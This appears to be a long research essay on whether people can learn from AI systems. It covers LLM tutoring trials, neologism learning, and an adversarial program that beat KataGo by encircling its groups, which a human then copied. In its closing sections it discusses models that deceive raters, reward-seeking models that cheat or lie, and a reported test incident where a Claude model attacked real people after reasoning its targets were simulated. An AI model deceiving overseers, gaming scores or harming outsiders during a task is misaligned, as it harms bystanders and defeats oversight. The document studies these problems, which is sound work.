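Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) tested this with 118 participants in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*. Each participant first discussed with a language model how to solve a problem, then carried out the solution without it. Participants therefore had to understand the plan well enough to execute it, whereas a good solution written by the model would not have shown that they understood anything.

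The researchers compared participants' performance with the models' own scores on standard tests. People tended to do better after planning with a stronger model, but the relation was inconsistent, and some models' partners did much better or worse than the models' scores would suggest. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a separate ability, which developers would have to train for. How well knowledge was passed on also depended on how people behaved in the conversation and which strategies they used.

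A weaker model could be the better partner. Suppose one model solves 90% of problems, but people can follow only 50% of its plans. Another solves 60%, and people can follow 80% of its plans. If people could solve none of the problems alone, they would succeed about 45% of the time with the stronger model and 48% with the weaker one.

This design tests whether people can use a plan for the problem they have just discussed. Someone who carries out the plan correctly may have learned a strategy, or may only have followed one answer and still be unable to plan the next problem alone.

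### Tutors for an entrance exam

A stricter test is to give people new questions. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) used questions modelled on the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Their 2,383 participants first took a 27-question test. For an hour, some then worked with a language model as a tutor, some worked with a human tutor on a video call, and a control group watched videos unrelated to the exam. Everyone then took a second test with different questions and no help.

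Students with AI tutors gained 6.15 percentage points more than the control group, which is between one and two extra correct answers. The gains below, in percentage points, allow for differences in starting scores:

| Tutor | Average gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (highest reasoning setting used) | 16.0 | 13.7 to 18.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 15.7 | 13.4 to 17.9 |
| Human tutors | 14.9 | 12.4 to 17.3 |
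| Gemma 4 31B | 13.1 | 10.7 to 15.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 13.0 | 10.9 to 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.6 | 9.8 to 15.4 |
| No tutor | 7.8 | 5.8 to 9.7 |

Twelve AI tutors taught both the mathematical and the verbal parts of the exam, and the researchers detected no difference among the tutors (p = 0.755). GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $21 a session, while Gemma 4 31B, an open model, cost about 7 cents. Each estimate is uncertain by at least two points in either direction, so the study could have missed differences of a few points.

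The choice of exam probably matters. GRE mathematics goes no further than high-school algebra, which even the weaker models can mostly do, so a stronger model's extra knowledge helped little. On harder material, a model's ability must matter more, because it cannot teach a method it does not know.

Northcutt and colleagues also had 51 expert tutors compare the models' lesson plans and practice problems. The experts had clear preferences, but some of the models they ranked low still produced learning gains similar to those from human tutors. The lessons experts prefer may therefore not teach students more.

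As a group, the AI tutors were statistically equivalent to the human ones. The evidence for any single model is weaker. Gemma 4 31B passed the researchers' test of equivalence, but its confidence interval allows for students gaining 3.9 points less than with a human tutor, and human tutoring added only about 7 points over no tutoring. No group practised GRE questions alone for an hour, so some of the benefit may have come from practice. The study also didn't test what students remembered later.

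Other work supports the idea that teaching is a separate ability. *TeachBench* (2026) reaches that conclusion from tests based on China's university entrance exam, although its students were language models. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared three set-ups of the same model. Telling the model to act as a teacher had no detectable benefit over ordinary conversation. A system built for learning produced the largest average gain, but the overall difference between the three set-ups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

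### Assistants that will teach or simply answer

Most students use an ordinary chatbot, which will explain the material or do the work, depending on what they ask for. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. They chose at random which students could use AI. Nearly all the students who used it chose ChatGPT, with the older model GPT-4o.

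On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been free to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead. These gains were 0.28 and 0.21 standard deviations, close to the average of 0.19 that Contractor and Reyes calculate from 14 other experiments.

The first figure may be too high because students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test. Leaving out those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules during the test a week later, but the evidence of a gain was weaker (p = 0.068). AI probably helped these students a little.

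Using a language model does not always help people learn. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in mathematics practice but 17% worse in the following exam, which they took without it. Contractor and Reyes mention a similar result in programming, where developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar code library did substantially worse on an unaided test.

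A board-game experiment is closer to the chess and Go cases, because the correct moves came from a machine. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) gave 111 people a GPT-5.5 coach for the end of a game of Othello. In Othello, players place discs on a 64-square board and turn over the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. The researchers computed the best next move and gave it to the coach, which could explain it, hint at it or just name it.

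Players with the coach finished with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for 100 people who played without one. When everyone then played two similar positions alone, the coached players were only 0.25 discs ahead, which could easily be chance (p = 0.55). They still rated their own success higher than the other group did.

Coached players who explained their own thinking in at least 40% of their messages did better than the other coached players, finishing 1.78 discs ahead of the uncoached group when they played alone. They don't seem to have been better players to begin with, since thinking aloud was unrelated to the measures of skill from before the coach became available. But they had chosen to think aloud, and may simply have been more interested in the game.

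The coach's replies also depended on what players wrote. When players asked for a solution, the odds that the coach would name the best move were about 13 times as high. When they thought aloud, it was more likely to give a hint or ask a question. To test whether the wording caused this, Li and colleagues reworded some of the messages and had models reply again, with the board and earlier conversation unchanged. Turning a message into a direct request for the next move produced more direct answers. The players therefore influenced how much the coach taught them, probably without realising it.

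### A teacher that keeps track of its student

Kim and colleagues want the model to take more responsibility for teaching people. Interpretability research usually examines a network from outside, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. In agentic interpretability, the model helps a person understand it during a conversation, using an estimate it builds of what that person knows.

The proposal has three components:

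- **Proactive assistance.** The model offers explanations and suggests what to explore without waiting for the right question.
- **Multi-turn interaction.** Understanding develops through a long exchange in which either side can go back and clarify.
- **A mutual mental model.** The model keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, and the person forms a better idea of how the model works.

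Unless a teacher knows what the learner already understands, it has to guess what to explain or explain everything at length. A person who has never studied string theory, for example, would have to keep reminding the model of that. Kim and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks slightly too hard for them to do alone but possible with guidance. To choose such tasks, a teacher has to know what the learner can already do.

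Researchers have imagined a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complicated positional play, then introduce a new concept under a label such as "super_chess_37", with puzzles chosen for that player. The player could also ask it questions, which the four grandmasters had no chance to do.

Models may already be fairly good at reasoning about a learner. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) compared them with people on a small task in which they taught a learner about a network of points and links. Most of the models taught almost as well as an ideal teacher would. Some people seemed to reason about what the learner knew, while others seemed to follow a simpler rule of thumb.

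Explaining itself is harder for a model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often cannot explain why they behave as they do, much as native speakers can use a grammatical rule without being able to state it. They hope a person's questions would help both the person and the model work out the reasons. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) is more cautious, because a model can give a fluent reason that has little to do with how it reached its answer. The method also depends on the model cooperating, so its proponents do not recommend it for detecting deception.

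### Measuring a lesson that the learner helps to write

A conversation is harder to repeat than a fixed set of puzzles because the learner's replies affect what the model writes next. Two people who start with the same question may get different lessons. The learner is therefore part of the procedure that researchers are trying to evaluate, a problem Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop."

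Researchers can test tutoring with experiments even though no two sessions are alike. Northcutt and colleagues assigned students to tutors at random and compared average scores. Such a trial can show that a tutor works, but it can't easily show which part of the conversation made the difference, or whether a change to the method would help, unless researchers recruit hundreds more people.

Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether people have learned a model's own concepts by asking them to predict its judgments. Suppose a person learns from a conversation with a model that it scores answers higher when the language is flowery. Researchers then show the person new answers and ask how the model would score each one. If the researchers cannot look up the model's judgments, they can measure a practical result, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up.

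*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a simple version of the prediction test. Twenty-eight people tried to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The study was small and used an old model, which gave explanations rather than a full conversation. Still, this result and the overconfident Othello players give us good reason not to judge a lesson by asking people whether they understood it.

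Language models might replace some of the human participants in early tests. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) had 14 models repeat earlier human studies of explanations to see whether the models would rank the explanations in the same order as the human studies had. In one of the human studies, people learned to predict blood alcohol levels. They were right 63.6% of the time after explanations of what would have changed the result, 61.4% after explanations of its causes, and 59.0% in the control group.

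A model does not have to match these scores to get the order right. If its error for each kind of explanation is ε and the average human score is μ, the order of two explanations is sure to survive when

|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

A model that scores every explanation ten points too high would still rank them correctly. But the human scores for blood alcohol differ by little more than two points, so a model whose errors vary by more than that between explanations may reverse the order. Kenny and colleagues found that the models' rankings generally tended to match the human ones, some much more reliably than others, and they recommend using models alongside human tests, not in place of them.

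Models are a particularly doubtful substitute for human students when the lesson is about something people don't know. Kenny and colleagues disguised the blood-alcohol problem because the models had probably seen the formula in training. Researchers can't be sure a disguise would work for a concept that only machines have, because the model playing the student may already share it with the model playing the teacher.

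### New words for a model's concepts

Research on new words has turned up an example of such sharing. Kim and colleagues see new words for machine concepts as a possible tool for teaching. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* outlined a method called neologism learning, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested it in detail. It works as follows:

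1. Add a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents every word as a list of numbers, so the new word needs a list too.
2. Collect questions that end by asking for an answer of the kind the new word stands for, with answers that show the concept.
3. Adjust the new word's numbers until the word makes answers like these more likely. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves as before whenever the word is absent.
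4. Ask the model what the word means.
5. Put the model's description in place of the word, and see whether the model still gives the same kind of answer.

In an early experiment, the researchers trained a word for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on answers one sentence long. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, it suggested "lack", which looked like a mistake. They tried it anyway, ending their questions by asking for "a lack answer". Gemma's recipe for tiramisu shrank to a few words naming the mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, followed by "Repeat." The average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

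To score a description, Hewitt and colleagues calculate how far it moves the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

score = (result with the description − usual result) / (result in the training examples − usual result)

The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" scores (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or about 65%. The researchers then trained words for seven concepts. To get longer descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turn the replies into one instruction. These are the scores for four of the concepts and the average for all seven:

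| Concept | The new word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A score above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the training examples. On average, the long descriptions worked nearly as well as the trained words, although nobody had trained Gemma to describe those words. Gemini may be partly responsible for this result. For the "like" concept, the researchers suspect that Gemini detected how often Gemma used "like" in its replies, which is different from Gemma explaining the word. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, also says that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

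The test checks whether a description works on a model, so a description can pass without telling a person anything. "Lack" also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4, but few people would guess that a "lack answer" is a short one. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A language model in the student's place might well appear to learn from a lesson that would confuse a person.

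The seven concepts were also ideas that people already had, so the researchers could tell whether the descriptions were right. They also trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer, a concept closer to a machine's own. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt. People can use the word to ask for these answers, but to show that they had learned the concept, they would have to pick such answers out themselves.

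### From known material to new ideas

Unlike the grandmasters, who studied new ideas without any explanation, the students in these tutoring experiments received explanations of things people already knew. Textbooks cover GRE algebra and gene editing. The exact best move in an Othello position may have been new to everyone, but the researchers had written the main principles of play into the coach's instructions. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of the research, answers its title question with a "conditional yes" and notes that most of the evidence comes from subjects such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to mark.

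Chess would be a natural place to combine explanations with new ideas, but *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that few researchers have tried to teach people using the knowledge in superhuman game programs. This has been difficult partly because the strongest chess programs cannot produce language, and language models play chess much worse. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) combined the two in a system called QUEEN. Extra layers let a small language model use the activations of a Leela Chess Zero network, which plays at a nearly superhuman level without search.

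They first trained the connection with questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check or where the pieces would be after several moves. QUEEN then learned from its own analysis. For each position, it explained what would happen after its most promising moves, combined these into one explanation of why one move was better than the others, and trained on the result. After seven rounds, its estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast games on the site Lichess. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071.

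QUEEN's explanations therefore come with much better moves than earlier language models could offer. A grandmaster would probably learn little from a system that plays at grandmaster level, but the same method could let a stronger system explain its moves. Bhaskar and colleagues judge the explanations by the strength of QUEEN's moves, its accuracy on puzzles, and ratings from language models for fluency and coherence. These measures don't show whether players find better moves on their own after reading the explanations, and in the GRE study even expert tutors' ratings poorly predicted how much students learned.

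## A flaw in Go programs that a machine found and a person learned to use

People can also learn from one machine how another fails. In 2022 researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, the Go program that other researchers had used to grade professionals' moves. The attacking program exploited a flaw in KataGo, and a strong amateur named Kellin Pelrine learned to use it by studying the attacking program's games. Because he learned about an AI system's weakness, this case is closer than the others to a finding in AI safety.

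### Training a program to beat one opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a program that plays far better than people on average could still fail badly. They chose KataGo because it was the strongest Go program available to the public. Their attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training it could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

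KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game, so that it would not learn to imitate its opponent. When looking ahead, a program trained by self-play predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, but the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started with random weights and would have lost nearly every game to KataGo at full strength, so the researchers first trained it against an early version and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

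A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker exploited this by getting KataGo to pass while it was behind under the scoring rules it had trained on. This worked only when KataGo searched very little, and a rule against passing too early stopped it. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and this attacker found a more serious flaw.

A Go program's visits are roughly the positions it considers before it moves. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any person, but the new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. With 10 million visits, KataGo can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, and the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

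The attacker plays badly against people. Wang and colleagues let the public play it on the KGS Go server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games the server ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. A team member who was new to Go also beat it. KataGo beats professionals, so a program that had become better at Go than KataGo would not lose to novices. The attacker must have been beating KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness.

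### A ring of stones

Go players call the empty points next to a group of connected stones its liberties. The opponent captures the group by filling the last one. The attack usually goes like this:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks as good as lost.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's stones join up in a ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

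KataGo often has plenty of time to escape, for example by capturing the small group inside the ring. In one game Pelrine analysed, even a player with only a few months' experience might have found a saving move. But KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

More search helps KataGo, but not enough to remove the flaw. Wang and colleagues took five games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits, and went back to the last position in each where it could still have won. They then gave it a billion visits to find the right move, and it chose a losing move in all five positions.

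### Pelrine's games

Pelrine, one of the researchers, is an expert player ranked 6 dan, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page on the project's website. He studied records of the attacker's games, then played without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team ran on the KGS server. It was the strongest program available there at the time.

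Pelrine then gave the same program three, five and nine extra stones at the start, and won each time. A professional with a nine-stone head start would beat virtually any opponent. He also beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. *Human games*, another page on the site, adds that he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

The best player in the world does much worse against KataGo with ordinary good play than Pelrine did. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, ranked first, beat it by two games to one with a two-stone head start, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. Shin had asked for the two stones, worth about 18 points, because he thought people could not beat AI in an even game (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. Shin faced a later version of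 KataGo than Pelrine did, so their results are not directly comparable, but Pelrine is plainly not eleven stones better than Shin. Pelrine did better because he knew something about KataGo that had little to do with playing good Go.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs had used it to practise and to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this flaw. Nobody ran a control group, but this history makes one hardly necessary. After the attack became known, other people used it to beat several more programs, including FineArt and ELF OpenGo, so learning the attack did not depend on Pelrine's particular talent.

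Pelrine learned a strategy from the attacker, because he could not win by repeating its moves. In each game he had to build a ring in a new position, hide the danger, and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to be decisive. He also used the strategy against Leela Zero, a program the attacker had not trained on, and seems to have done better than the attacker, which won only 8 of 132 games against it. The comparison is rough, because Leela Zero could use up to 40,000 visits in the attacker's games, and Pelrine is much better at the rest of Go. But the attacker was also still predicting KataGo's replies, while Pelrine could adjust to his opponent.

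Some people may already have known part of what he learned. Wang and colleagues list rings among the known weaknesses of Go programs, although they had not heard of this weakness before they trained the attacker. But nobody knew that a player could produce such rings in game after game and win with them.

### How far anyone understands the cause

Pelrine also learned part of a principle. Search protects KataGo when it looks far enough ahead to see the capture, so a good trap has to become inescapable long before the capture. The attacker's games fit this explanation. When it beat KataGo at 1,600 visits, KataGo's last chance to escape came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. When it beat KataGo at 10 million visits, the average was 8.4.

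Pelrine later applied the reasoning behind the attack in a way the attacker apparently had not. Against a repaired KataGo, he arranged for the last threat against the ring to also be a natural move for another purpose, so that KataGo would be less likely to examine its effect on the ring.

It is much less clear why KataGo misjudges rings. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that it counts the same liberties several times. The network passes information about a group from stone to stone, and in a ring that information can return to where it started without the network detecting the repeat. The network might then rate a ring with four liberties as safe as a group with twelve. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

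Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions, one with the ring intact and one in which moving or recolouring a stone or two had broken it. One layer has 256 channels, each holding a value for every point on the board, and two or three of them reacted strongly to the difference. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels. The researchers think these channels may only show the effects of an error that begins in an earlier layer.

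Another possible cause was the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu thought it might have learned a local rule that fails for large groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a strong Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. It had the same flaw. In one position on an 11 × 11 board, Black was winning, but the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

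That result rules out convolution as the cause, although a transformer might also count liberties twice. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play. Rings are rare in ordinary games, and a program that only plays itself faces an opponent with the same weakness, which won't exploit its mistakes. If so, the training that let Go programs find moves unknown to people also left them unable to judge a shape that amateurs judge easily.

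### Attempts to repair the flaw

Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. He spent hours adding examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023 the original attacker hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

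Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of Wu's repair and tried two of their own. One was an arms race, in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The other was the vision transformer. They then trained attackers against each program, which used 65,536 visits:

| Program under attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training, as a share of the program's |
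|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

The last figure in the table is high because the transformer had had very little training compared with KataGo.

After nine rounds of repairs, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers in nearly every game if it searched even a little, but it lost to new attackers that made rings of a different size or put a different group inside them. People hardly notice these differences, and Tseng and colleagues say an amateur can defend against any of the attacks virtually every time. KataGo needed new examples for each kind of ring, while a person who has understood one can handle the others.

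The repairs made the flaw harder for people to exploit. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy one of the new attacks on the December 2023 version, even at only 512 visits. A variant with a larger ring worked on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. He found the vision transformer easier to beat, and did so at 65,536 visits. These games show that a person can still win this way, but not that anyone could win 14 games out of 15 against a repaired program, as he did before the repairs.

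It is unclear whether the latest programs still have the flaw. The project page *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* presents ResTNet, a design that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, as a way to handle such long-range patterns. Tseng and colleagues report that a network of this kind was less vulnerable to a set of ring positions than a convolutional one, but still had some weakness.

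KataGo itself is moving to transformers. Its May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, announced experimental support for training them. The analysis service AI Sensei has since adopted the new networks and promises fewer misreadings of complicated fights in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. But nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against ring attacks. KataGo was already far stronger than any person when the attacker first beat it, so greater strength is not a good reason to assume that the new networks are safe.

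### Why this lesson was learnable

Pelrine told the Financial Times that the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, according to Mezha. Finding it had taken more than a million games between programs. The method was hard for people to discover, possible to learn and obviously better than what they had been doing, so it met the conditions that Brinkmann and colleagues propose for lasting adoption.

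Go made the learning easier in several ways. Every game ended in a clear win or loss, so Pelrine knew whether he had applied the idea correctly. He could play as many games as he liked against a program that did not change between them, which let him keep trying after 20 failures. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas, by contrast, had only four examples of each. A ring is also easy to draw and to recognise anywhere on the board.

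People couldn't learn from every successful attack. Early in training, the attacker was already beating a weak version of KataGo that did no search, but the team's Go expert could find no consistent strategy in those games. If the researchers had stopped there, they would have proved that KataGo could fail but had little idea how.

Another attack was easy to describe but hard to carry out. Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needs to take a stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it, so a group that KataGo had counted as captured survives. This attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits.

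Pelrine could set up the shape easily, and he won with it when KataGo used a single visit, but he failed every time at 256 and 512 visits. KataGo has to rate the gift highly enough to play it, but must not search that part of the board deeply enough to find what follows. So the moves elsewhere must be neither too attractive nor too unattractive. Pelrine could explain this balance, but he could not judge it precisely enough to win at the higher visit counts.

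## Whether these gains carry over to AI safety

Kellin Pelrine learned about a weakness in an AI system by playing against it and seeing who won. Researchers in AI safety, who try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, want to learn much more than that from machines. They want to know what a model knows, what it is aiming at, and how it would behave in situations nobody has tried. The cases so far give some idea of when people can learn such things:

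| Case | Score | Independent check | Reason to mislead people | Time to learn | What people gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess endgame tables | Win or draw, and moves to the win | A second table built from scratch | None | Long study, never completed | Answers and parts of a strategy |
| Go openings | Games won and estimated win rates | Results against other people | None | Years | Strategies |
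| AlphaZero's chess ideas | Agreement with AlphaZero | Partial, using other programs | None | Four examples per idea | Perhaps some strategies |
| Reward networks | Points | Adding up the points | None | Minutes | A strategy |
| Unit distance disproof | Whether the proof is valid | Experts read it | None known | Weeks | A principle |
| Riemann proof | Whether the proof is valid | Several proof checkers | None known | Unfinished after two weeks | An answer and an outline |
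| Sex from retinal photographs | Correct guesses | Patients' records | None | 15 minutes | A strategy |
| Language models as tutors | Exam marks | Tests without the tutor | Little, though a model may try to please | An hour | Strategies other people already knew |
| The flaw in KataGo | Games won | More games | None, since it misled only KataGo | Not measured | A strategy and part of a principle |

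In the clearest successes, people could check whether they had understood an idea without having to trust the machine. Their mistakes also did not increase the machine's reward, since a Go program is rewarded for winning, whatever a professional believes about a corner pattern.

The idea also has to be short enough for a person to grasp. The endgame tables meet the first two conditions perfectly, but John Roycroft still learned only parts of the method.

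Every case in the table has a score, so the table cannot show that people need one to learn. Researchers choose tasks with scores partly because they could not otherwise tell whether anyone had learned. People may have learned something important from a machine about a question that has no score, but that would be very hard to prove.

### Microscope AI

Optimists argue that advanced models will contain knowledge about the world, and about AI systems, that no person has. People have already learned some things of this kind from machines. If they could learn much more this way, they could judge for themselves what powerful systems were doing and would not have to leave as many decisions to them.

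The best-known version is microscope AI, an idea that comes from Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in 2019 and again in 2020. It works like this:

1. Train a network to predict some body of data, without giving it a task to carry out in the world.
2. Use interpretability tools to check that the network has not learned to pursue goals of its own anyway.
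3. Use the same tools to read out what it has learned about the data.
4. Let people act on that knowledge, without ever running the model as an agent.

The Alzheimer's blood test is a small example of the last two steps. Goodfire and Prima Mente replaced a very large network with a formula that uses 11 measurements of DNA fragments. If larger studies confirm the formula, doctors could use it without the network. The proposal is attractive for safety because a formula has no aims and so cannot mislead anyone on purpose.

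Reading out everything an advanced model knows would be far harder. Schut and colleagues described one AlphaZero idea in more detail than the others, but they could not state the principle behind even that one. According to Hubinger, Olah thinks a network's concepts may become clearer as the network approaches human ability, then more alien as it surpasses human ability. If Olah is right, the tools would work worst on the knowledge people most need help understanding.

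Microscope AI also competes with agents. A person who studies a model's knowledge and then acts on it will usually be slower than a model that acts directly, so a company that uses only microscope AI may lose business to one that uses agents. Developers have mostly chosen agents so far. Microscope AI is therefore more promising for answering a few important questions, such as why a certain kind of model fails, than for replacing the way people use AI.

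### Safety judgements have no score

A Go player who misunderstands a corner pattern will lose games, but a researcher who wrongly concludes that a model is safe may see nothing go wrong for years, because the failure depends on a situation that has not come up yet. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can test a model in every possible environment, so it relies on proxies such as fixed sets of test tasks and observations of the model in use.

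Suppose a model does something dangerous in one in every 10,000 situations. If researchers test it in 1,000 situations chosen at random, there is about a 90% chance that they will see nothing wrong. They could learn a great deal about how the model behaves in those situations and still be mistaken about whether it ever does anything dangerous.

The best reply is that some safety work does have a score, because someone who claims to have found a flaw can demonstrate it. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers used a Claude model to find an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check this attack by running the code for a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK and seeing whether it recovers the keys. The researchers' other result, a faster attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher, is harder to confirm. A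 formal proof can help, but an expert still has to check that it proves the right statement.

Finding flaws is therefore the part of safety where people are most likely to learn from machines as Pelrine did. Wang and colleagues needed only one successful attacker to prove that KataGo had a flaw, but the repaired KataGo's wins over earlier attackers did not prove that it was safe, because new attackers still beat it.

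Researchers have also made benchmarks for common kinds of bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes success in alignment research, which tries to get models to pursue the aims their developers intend, as enormously hard to measure. But it points to benchmarks for deception, flattering users and giving in to prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. A benchmark lets a researcher learn by trial and error, as a Go player does, provided that a better score means a safer model.

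### The guarded diamond

Training can reward a language model for misleading people, which AlphaZero's training never did. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers. People can only rate an answer by what they believe, so a false answer can get a good rating if the rater thinks it's true.

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, meaning information that a model holds internally and may not report when asked. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. Before the system acts, a network called the predictor works out what the vault's camera will show. People approve a plan if the predicted video shows the diamond in its place.

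A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor probably has to represent the theft in its activations to predict that video in detail. People therefore train a second network, called a reporter, to read those activations and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", using cases in which they are sure of the answer.

Two very different reporters could do well in this training. A direct translator says what the predictor knows. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that:

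| What has happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and the video shows it | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond is gone and the video shows an empty stand | No | No |
| The diamond is gone and the video shows a picture of it | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only when the video is misleading, and in that case people don't know which answer to reward. Their labelling mistakes can also make training favour the human simulator. If a picture fools them in five of 1,000 videos, the human simulator will agree with all 1,000 of their labels and the direct translator with only 995.

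This problem is most serious for machine-unique knowledge, because people most need an honest reporter when the machine has information they lack, and they cannot label those cases.

Researchers have suggested several ways around this problem. One is to favour simple reporters, in the hope that conveying the predictor's information takes a simpler network than simulating a person. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered this and other training methods, and for each they described a situation in which it might fail. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so a method that fails in a network they imagined could still work on real ones.

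Collin Burns and colleagues took a more practical approach, using the contrast pairs that later inspired the search for AlphaZero's ideas. They looked for a direction in a language model's activations that gives opposite scores to a statement and its negation, such as "the diamond is there" and "the diamond is not there." The method uses no labels, so human labeling mistakes cannot affect it, and Burns has argued that methods of this kind should continue to work on superhuman models. However, a person's beliefs also give opposite answers to a statement and its negation, so the method might find the model's representation of what a person would believe instead of its representation of what is true.

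Researchers can also stage thefts. They then know the truth even when the camera does not show it, and can check which kind of reporter they have. This is probably the best test available, but it covers only tricks the researchers have thought of.

### What a model says and what it does

Christiano has since become more worried about what models learn from being scored. In lectures from late 2026, he argues that present training methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A human simulator would be an example of a model that cheats, since it scores well by matching the rater's beliefs.

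A model's answers can also fail to predict its behaviour even when it isn't deliberately lying. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

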